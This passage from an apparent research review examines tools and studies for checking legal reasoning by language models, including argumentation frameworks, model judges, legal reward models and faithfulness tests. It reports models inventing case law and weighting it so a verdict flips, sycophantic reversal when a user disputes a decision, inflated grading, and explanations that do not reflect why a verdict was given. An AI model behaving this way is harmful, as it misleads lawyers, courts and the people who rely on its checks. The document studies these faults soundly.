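The model could still record the exception as a competing rule and give the wrong rule priority, but a lawyer could check that choice more easily than a numerical weight. The lawyer can look up whether the 2015 judgment limits the old test, but no legal authority states whether the argument from legitimate interest deserves a weight of 0.6 or 0.9.

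### Contesting one argument

These systems are attractive mainly because a reviewer can reject part of the reasoning and see the result change. In one example from Freedman and colleagues, Mixtral gave a fallacious argument against a true claim a weight of 0.9, which made the output "false". When a user reduced the weight to 0.5, the output became "true". In the parking example, a lawyer who had read the judgment could correct the output by raising the exception's weight from 0.6 to 0.9.

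Freedman and colleagues prove two properties of DF-QuAD:

- Raising the weight of an argument that helps the claim never lowers the claim's score, and raising the weight of one that hurts it never raises the score.
- Adding an argument has the same kind of effect, depending on whether the new argument helps or hurts the claim.

An argument helps the claim if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks. A reply to an objection therefore helps, because the reply attacks the objection, which attacks the claim.

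These properties guarantee the direction of any change in the score, but not that the score will change. Freedman and colleagues write in their introduction that an intervention will have a "measurable effect", which is stronger than what they prove for DF-QuAD. Suppose two arguments with strengths of 1.0 and 0.9 attack a claim. DF-QuAD gives them a combined strength of 1.0, which stays the same if a reviewer lowers the weaker one to 0.5. Another formula, the quadratic energy model, satisfies a stricter version of the properties that guarantees the score will change, but the change may be too small to affect the output.

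The guarantee that the formula responds predictably also applies when the reviewer is wrong, so a lawyer who dislikes the output can lower the weight of a sound objection until the claim passes. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application that lets people inspect and contest the arguments, but this doesn't establish that they contest the right ones. Freedman and colleagues left evaluations with human users for future work.

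#### Finding the arguments worth contesting

A reviewer with limited time needs to know which arguments affect the result. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests this by removing arguments one at a time and recomputing the outcome. In the second row of the parking table, removing the exception would raise the score from 0.45 to 0.90 and reverse the output, whereas removing the supporting argument would lower it to 0.05 and leave the output unchanged. A lawyer should therefore check the exception first.

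ARGORA organises a discussion among several model "experts" into a graph of supporting and attacking arguments. Jin and colleagues report competitive accuracy, and when the experts initially disagreed, the system moved towards the right answer more often than it introduced a new error. Removing arguments to find the decisive ones works only for arguments already in the graph. If the model never mentioned a relevant exception, every remaining argument might look sound and the reviewer would have nothing to contest.

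#### Making a correction last

In ArgLLMs, a correction applies only to the claim under review. Dejl, Williams and Toni point out that such corrections leave the decision logic unchanged, so the system can repeat its mistake in the next case. A law firm that corrected the weight of the legitimate-interest exception in one memo might have to correct it again in the next.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) describes ArgEval, which is meant to allow corrections that apply across cases. It was tested on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. On a ranking score where 1 is perfect, the model gpt-oss-20b scored 0.958 alone and between 0.963 and 0.974 with four versions of ArgLLMs. Eight versions of ArgEval scored between 0.851 and 0.965. However, ArgEval processed only 1.2 to 4.5 million input tokens (short pieces of text),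 compared with at least 80 million for the ArgLLMs versions.

In legal work, a shared set of arguments would resemble a rule store. It could carry corrections over to later memos, but a mistaken correction would then affect all of them.

### The cheapest way to change the result

*ARGUS* (Xiao and Li, 2026) represents a model's explanation of its own answer as a Dung framework. An engine then computes which arguments stand, using either the grounded extension or preferred extensions. If new evidence makes the explanation inconsistent, ARGUS looks for the smallest change to the framework that gives a target argument the required status.

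The contract dispute illustrates what the "smallest change" could mean in law. New evidence of insanity (argument B) attacks the argument for a contract (A). Suppose the goal is to have A accepted again, and that adding or deleting an argument or an attack counts as one change.

| Edit | Cost | What it means in law |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the attack from B to A | 1 | Insanity has no effect on the contract |
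| Delete B | 1 | Ignore the medical evidence |
| Add C, that the doctor examined the wrong man, and its attack on B | 2 | Answer the medical evidence |

The two repairs with the lowest penalties discard the law or the evidence, so a legal system would have to penalize those edits heavily or forbid them. The remaining repair is useful as a research task because it identifies what the plaintiff would have to prove, but it becomes dangerous if a model invents C to complete it.

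It would be safer to hold the status of the established exception fixed and ask which parts of the memo then have to change. The memo's conclusion should not be the target, because the repair could then hide the error.

Xiao and Li show that an algorithm can efficiently decide whether a repair within a given cost exists under the grounded extension. With preferred extensions the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. This is another practical reason to use the grounded extension, although the graph of a short memo would usually be small enough for either.

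Xiao and Li tested ARGUS on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, and FEVER, a set of factual claims to check against Wikipedia. ARGUS improved faithfulness by 10.3% and contestability by 14.5% over the strongest competing argumentation method. These are relative gains, so a rise from 50 to about 55 points is a 10.3% gain. Neither test involved deciding whether an exception was legally valid.

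### Recording warrants and defeaters

ARGUS changes an explanation, while *TRACE* specifies a permanent record of how a system reached its conclusion and what later changed that conclusion. Each record has fields for the claim, the premises, the defeaters, the attacks between arguments, and the *warrants*, which are the often unstated rules that connect an argument's premises to its conclusion.

In the suggested procedure, a model extracts the claim and its reasons from a passage of text, identifies the argument scheme, and uses the scheme's critical questions to look for defeaters. It marks each part of the argument as stated by the author, confirmed by the author on request, supplied by the system, absent, or contradictory. A rule such as the grounded extension then resolves the attacks. The output is a decision to accept, qualify, revise, defer or reject the claim, and a list of what is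 missing.

These labels could reveal repairs that the model made silently, such as adding a rule to connect "deterrent" with "penalty". If the model could find no plausible rule, it would have to reject the step. The memo's author might confirm a false rule when asked, so the procedure also includes asking what supports each warrant. Someone still has to check that support against the law.

To show how attacks are settled, *TRACE* uses an argument that schools should fund music lessons to raise maths scores, because pupils who take lessons score higher. It faces three objections: family income may explain both facts, stronger pupils may be more likely to take music, and experiments have generally found no such benefit. A reply to the income objection says that some studies control for income, but the system rates this reply too weak to succeed. The grounded extension contains the three objections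 and excludes the original argument. The original argument would be excluded even if the reply succeeded, because the other two objections would still defeat it. In a closer case, the model's assessment of one reply could decide the result before the engine ran.

#### Legal tests without results

*TRACE* lists five things to test in a legal argument: whether the rule fits, the authority behind it, the precedents, the burden of proof, and the values the argument relies on. The result can be that the argument meets the standard, fails its burden, or depends on the jurisdiction. These tests would cover some unsupported inferences, and the test of rule fit might expose a doctrinal conflation. But *TRACE* only lists the legal tests, whereas it defines formulas for errors such as confusing correlation with causation.

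The proposed benchmark also has general measures that would suit legal memos:

- The wrong-acceptance rate is the share of unsupported, overstated or invalid arguments that the system accepts, with or without qualifications.
- Defeater recall measures how many of the known defeaters the system finds.
- Deferral quality measures whether the evidence a system asks for would actually change or justify its verdict.

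Nobody has yet run the benchmark, so *TRACE* has no results for law or any other subject. Its clearest legal use may be keeping old arguments up to date. If new information defeats a premise, the proposed system would send every record that relies on it back for review. After the Supreme Court overruled *Casey*, for example, it could have flagged arguments that depended on *Casey* through a case such as *Reynolds*. This would work only if the records included that dependence and someone entered the overruling.

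### When the model invents the argument and its weight

ArgLLMs can run without any outside source, and in the published tests the same model wrote the arguments and weighed them. Suppose the model invents a recent decision that restores the old test, adds it to the second row of the parking table as another supporting argument, and gives it a weight of 0.9. The combined support rises from 0.8 to 0.98 and the final score from 0.45 to 0.54, which changes the output from "not a penalty" to "penalty".

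The explanation is still faithful to the calculation, because the score follows exactly from the arguments and weights shown. It does not explain why the model gave the false decision a weight of 0.9. The prompt includes an instruction to consider whether each argument is accurate and truthful, but a model that treats its own invention as real is unlikely to detect the error.

A reviewer who looks up the decision can set its weight to zero, which returns the score to 0.45. A bare verdict would not show the reviewer which argument to remove. This check works less well when a real case is cited for a principle it does not contain, as in the Delaware brief, because the reviewer has to read the decision. An invented objection can do as much harm by defeating a sound argument.

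More training might improve the weights. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) train models to write and score arguments, and also allow the verdict "uncertain". That verdict would suit a borderline score such as 0.54. But if training rewarded only correct verdicts, a model could still learn to reach the right answer through a false argument.

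Asking several models for weights would help only if they made different mistakes. *TRACE* includes an approximation for this:

effective number of models = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Five models with a correlation of 0.8 would count as about 1.2 independent models. If all five had learned the old penalty test from the same century of decisions, their agreement would be weak evidence that the test was still good law.

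*TRACE* also acknowledges that its automatic checks test only whether a record is consistent, so a system that fabricates evidence can pass all of them. A legal checker could keep an argument out of the calculation until a person had confirmed the authority it cites. It would list unconfirmed arguments separately as points to research, including any that might defeat the memo. The engine would then decide fewer questions, but an invented case could no longer change its answer just because a model judged it convincing.

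## Model judges and tests of faithful reasoning

A lawyer can check a memo by asking a second language model to grade it, without using a rule store or an argument graph. Researchers call this method *LLM-as-a-judge*. Several of the systems described so far use a model for part of the checking, such as extracting factors or reviewing argument graphs. A model judge instead assesses the whole argument, which makes it the main alternative to formal checking.

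### Marking a Polish exam

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and its candidates take an exam that includes writing a judgment in two hours. For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the 2025 exam. The official committee marked the models' judgments by its usual standards. GPT-4o then marked the same judgments, with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt.

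| Author of the judgment | Total out of 100, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions out of 30, committee | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o | Language out of 10, committee | Language, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 | 3 | 8 |

The pass mark was 50, so all three judgments failed under the committee's marking and passed easily under GPT-4o's. Subtracting a fixed number of points from GPT-4o's marks would not make them match the committee's. The committee placed the best and worst judgments 29 points apart, while GPT-4o placed all three within five points of each other and gave Claude's a higher mark than GPT-4.1's.

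Some of the mistakes that GPT-4o overlooked resemble doctrinal conflation. Bielik confused a ban on supplementing documents with the question of whether the bid met the requirements. GPT-4.1 did not distinguish the content of a bid from its supporting documents. Claude cited articles that do not exist. Although GPT-4o had the correct analysis for comparison, it gave each judgment 28 out of 30 for its use of legal provisions.

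This is a small test, with one case, three scripts and a judge model from 2024. In the published account of its comments, the committee also faults Claude for naming one adjudicator when the case needed three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the same case needed one. One of these criticisms must be wrong, but an error this small cannot explain gaps of 51 to 77 points.

GPT-4o's marks for language were close to the committee's for the two stronger scripts. Models also did well on narrow questions of fact. Karp and colleagues had GPT-4.1 extract details such as filing dates and fees from 101 procurement cases, which it did with about 98% accuracy. An ordinary program then calculated the deadlines. This is closer to formal checking than to using a model as a judge, because the model supplies facts and fixed rules determine what follows from them.

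### How far a good advocate can sway the judge

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, first published in April 2026) tested much stronger model judges on 15 appeal cases in which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of every case. Twenty judge set-ups, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then decided the cases after reading one argument for each side, always written by different advocates.

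Each advocate appeared on either side at random, so it should win about half its contests if the quality of the advocacy makes no difference. For a pair of advocates, Suttle and Lillis define a judge's *persuadability* as

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of contests between them. If one advocate wins 75 contests out of 100, p₂ is 0.25. The measure runs from 0, when the two win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins.

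Averaged over all pairs, persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of the time on average. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 as judges, the figure was about 60% to 63%. In the pair with the widest gap, the more successful advocate won from 63% to just over 90% of contests, depending on the judge.

These figures do not show that the model judges made legal errors, because a good judge should respond to a better argument and the cases have no agreed right answer. It is unclear whether the winning arguments were better. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100. Both graduates and the model judges rated GPT-5.1 highest, but the model judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last and neither graduate did.

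A low score can also be misleading, because a judge that decides at random is not persuadable either. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had one of the lowest scores, but when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two sides, it changed its decision in 58% of contests. The six set-ups using the largest commercial models changed their decisions in 11% to 18% of contests.

Some of those changes may be ordinary inconsistency. When GPT-5.1 at low effort saw no arguments, it gave its most common answer to each case 89% of the time on average, so two identical requests would disagree about 11% to 20% of the time. Reversing the order changed 13.8% of its decisions, which is within that range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its larger thinking budget was more consistent without arguments, at 97%. Two identical requests to it would disagree only about 3% to 6% of the time, but reversing the order changed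 18.1% of its decisions.

#### When the judge hears only one side

Another of Suttle and Lillis's experiments is closer to checking a legal memo, which usually argues for one side. Each judge first decided a case without any arguments, then read an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed its decision in 82% of trials. The strongest judges changed their decisions much less often: Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7% to 11% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% to 18%, and GPT-5.1 in 17% to 19%.

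But when the same argument arrived as a user's reply to Claude's own earlier decision, Claude changed that decision in 55% to 66% of trials. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained for helpfulness to agree with the user. A model may therefore withdraw its criticism of a memo when a lawyer disputes it, even if the lawyer hasn't answered the criticism. It would be safer to give the memo and the reply to a fresh copy of the model, without indicating which of them the lawyer wrote.

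### Training a judge to value grounded answers

Another way to get a better judge is to train one. A *reward model* scores answers, usually so that another model can learn from the scores. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (September 2026), Franzone, Noël and colleagues trained reward models to favour *grounding*, which means keeping to what the retrieved documents support, and *abstention*, which means declining to answer when the documents do not contain the answer.

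The researchers started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each came with ten passages, which either included the one that supports the answer or left out everything on that topic. Four models answered the questions, and a fifth, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the answers. If the supporting passage was missing, the better answer was the one that declined. Otherwise the researchers compared two answers on four points in order, and the first difference settled which was better:

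1. Whether it attempts the question.
2. Whether the passages support it.
3. Whether it is legally correct.
4. Whether it includes the essential conditions, exceptions and qualifications.

The last point covers some missing defeaters, but it matters only when two answers tie on every earlier point. The procedure produced 1,220 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model succeeds on a pair if it scores the better answer higher, so random guessing would succeed on about 50% of pairs.

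Before training, the small model Ministral-8B got 59.3% of the legal pairs right. Training on general examples raised this to 67.6%, and adding the legal examples lowered it to 66.0%. Accuracy reached 84.9% only after the researchers dealt with the length of the answers.

Length matters because the usual score for an answer is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that such a model assigns to each token. Each logarithm is zero or negative, so longer answers tend to score lower. For example, a refusal of ten tokens averaging −1 scores −10, while an answer of 100 tokens averaging −0.5 scores −50, even though its tokens are more probable on average. The researchers removed this advantage of short answers in the legal test by using the average per token. They also rewrote refusals and bad answers in the training examples to match the good ones in length, so that a model could not learn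 to prefer answers by length alone. However, the rewritten refusals followed templates, and the model may also have learned to recognise their wording.

The training carried over to some American law. On yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, the model almost always answered "yes", so it missed nearly every question whose answer was "no". On bar exam questions, which involve more complicated disputes, accuracy rose only from 56.4% to 60.7%, which could be due to chance. A trained judge may therefore be more useful for detecting that a source does not support a claim than for deciding between two plausible legal arguments.

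No legal expert checked the labels. Three other models labelled the same answers, and 91.7% of the preferences stayed the same. This shows the labels are consistent, but models can miss the same problems, and GPT-4o's marks in Poland show how much a model can miss.

### Prakken's case for symbolic methods

In his inaugural lecture at Utrecht University, *Can Computers Argue Like a Lawyer?*, Prakken (2024) defends the older, symbolic approach mainly because people can check it. Experts can read a symbolic system's rules, assess its method of reasoning separately and interpret its output without ambiguity. They don't know what knowledge a language model used or how it applied it, and they have to interpret its prose output. They can only test the model's results, and Prakken thinks nobody yet knows how to do this properly for legal argument.

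He also warns against confusing a prediction with a justification. Suppose judges consider whether the accused would lose a job by going to prison. Unemployment is more common in some districts than others, so a program trained on past sentences could learn to use the accused's address. It might predict sentences well, but a judge could not give the address as a reason for a sentence. A model judge could have a similar fault if it approved arguments because they resembled ones that had won.

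Prakken would still use language models, but to translate between ordinary language and a symbolic system that does the reasoning. The Dutch police already have a similar tool, with simpler language processing, that advises people who are thinking of reporting fraud by an online shop. It extracts facts from the complaint and uses ASPIC+ to build arguments for and against fraud. For example, a failure to deliver counts towards fraud, and a well-known quality mark counts against it. The task is manageable partly because the tool doesn't have to settle disputed evidence, which the police investigate later.

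One counterargument is that model judges need no hand-built rules and keep improving, and Prakken concedes much of this. He accepts that the difficulty of encoding knowledge has confined symbolic systems mostly to small, specialised areas, and that language models may eventually argue reliably enough on their own. Even then, he thinks, formal models of argument would help people write better prompts and analyse the language models' output.

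The reply is most convincing for missing defeaters, because a model judge may have learned in training of an exception that is missing from the rule store. In the parking case, a model that had learned of the 2015 judgment could produce an objection to the memo even if nobody had written a rule about legitimate interests. Encoded rules can also be wrong. Prakken describes a benefits system based on a law that allowed late applications with a "reasonable excuse". The system's designers decided that anyone up to seven days late had such an excuse and that nobody else did, which took a decision away from the courts.

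However, inspection is valuable because a reviewer who reads the seven-day rule in the benefits example can see what is wrong and correct it, which a mark of 88 out of 100 doesn't make possible. A model judge is therefore more useful when it makes specific objections that a lawyer can look up than when it gives a grade. Better models will probably make better objections, but a lawyer will still need to check the important ones.

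None of these works compares a formal checker with a model judge on the same legal arguments. The contract and tax experiments come closest, but they compared ways of answering questions, not ways of finding faults in an existing argument. Prakken writes in his 2024 review of experiments that symbolic systems would score perfectly on formalised versions of the rule-application tasks given to language models. This is a fair point about the reasoning, but it assumes that somebody has already formalised the tasks. A useful comparison would give both methods the same ordinary memos and count the hours people spent on preparation for each method.

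### Whether the verdict depends on the cited authority

When a model judge explains its grade, the explanation may be a good argument without being the reason for the grade. The same applies to the model that wrote the memo when it explains its answer. Prakken's review relates this to philosophers' distinction between the *context of justification*, which concerns whether the stated reasons support a conclusion, and the *context of discovery*, which concerns how someone arrived at it.

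A model's written argument can be legally sound without describing how the model reached its answer. A model might recognise the name *ParkingEye v Beavis*, recall who won, and then write a sound argument about legitimate interests that played no part in its answer. Another model might apply the old penalty test and describe that reasoning accurately in a memo that is still wrong in law.

A lawyer checking a memo before filing it mainly needs to know whether the argument is good, and formal checking addresses that question. It cannot show why the model gave its answer, because the checking engine receives only the finished argument. Finding that out requires changing the model's input or examining its internal computation.

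*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, October 2026) tested seven open-weight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. The prompt required each model to name the authority it relied on and give a verdict. The researchers then changed the authority but not the facts, and recorded whether the answer changed.

| Dataset | What the researchers changed | How often the answer changed, by model |
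|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights cases | The article at issue, such as privacy replaced by torture | 30.0% to 76.7% (range shared with the next row) |
| US Supreme Court opinions | The area of law at issue, such as criminal procedure replaced by economic activity | 30.0% to 76.7% |
| ContractNLI, confidentiality agreements | The obligation at issue | 43.3% to 50.0% |
| CaseHOLD, US court decisions | The name of the cited precedent, replaced by "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0% to 21.7% |

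The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is poor evidence that the verdict depends on it.

The percentages in the table are hard to interpret. In the first three datasets, the change produces a new legal question, and the right answer to both questions may be "no". The researchers chose cases so that the right answer to the original question was "yes" in half of them. If the right answer to every replacement question were "no", a perfect model would change its answer 50% of the time. The ContractNLI results could therefore be close to ideal. The low rates on CaseHOLD are also ambiguous, since a careful reader could often choose the right holding from the rest of the excerpt without knowing the name of the case.

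Sadhu and colleagues recognise this problem for the first three datasets. They treat the rates as descriptive and regard cases where the two right answers differ as a cleaner test. They report that their conclusion holds under that test.

They also measured how much of the change came from wording alone. On the comparison between privacy and torture, changing the article altered 31.0% to 58.6% of the answers, depending on the model. Rewording the original question without changing its meaning altered 13.8% to 23.3%. The estimates are rough because there were only 30 cases per model. The 95% interval for the lowest figure, 31.0%, runs from 13.8% to 48.3%.

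To see when each verdict formed, the researchers estimated the model's current answer from its internal activations at the end of every sentence. The answer never settled before the model first named the authority. This is weak evidence that the authority also came first in the reasoning, because the models usually repeated the question's authority in their opening sentence, which left little time for the answer to settle earlier.

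### Which words produce the verdict

In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined which phrases in a case push a model towards its verdict. An earlier version, *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), describes tests on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, two of them built for law.

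For each case, legal experts chose ten informative phrases. The method considers all 1,024 combinations of hidden and visible phrases and the score that the model gives the verdict for each one. In simplified form, the joint effect of phrases *a* and *b* is

I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅)

where *v* is the score when only the phrases in brackets are visible. If the joint effect is zero, the two phrases together add no more than the sum of what each adds alone. The same approach extends to larger groups, and a second kind of effect occurs when any phrase in a group is visible.

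Sixteen legal experts and volunteers marked each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. Forbidden phrases included those describing another person's acts. A joint effect counted as reliable if its group of phrases contained at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. By this standard, more than half of the effects were unreliable, even where the verdict appeared correct.

In one case, Andy bit Charlie, and Bob then killed Charlie with a shovel. SaulLM, a legal model, correctly judged that Andy had committed assault. The phrase "with a shovel" raised the score for that verdict by 0.93, while "bit" raised it by 0.33. Only 41.5% of the total strength of the effects was reliable.

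The standard may be too strict. A model judging Andy has to work out which acts were Bob's, so phrases about Bob could influence the score as part of sound reasoning. With enough joint effects, the formula can reproduce any set of 1,024 scores exactly, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the model reasons this way. The finding that a small number of effects accounts for most of the scores is better evidence.

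A simpler test in the same study needs no such formula. When the victim was described as a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, SaulLM concluded that two men who took his belongings had committed robbery. When the researchers changed the victim to a volunteer or a programmer, the answer became "Not mentioned". A written argument for the original verdict could have cited the knife and the stolen belongings and been sound. A formal check would have passed it without revealing that the answer depended on the victim's job. Prakken regards such influences as a problem even when the written reasons are acceptable, because the law sometimes permits more than one decision and a bias could determine which one the model defends.
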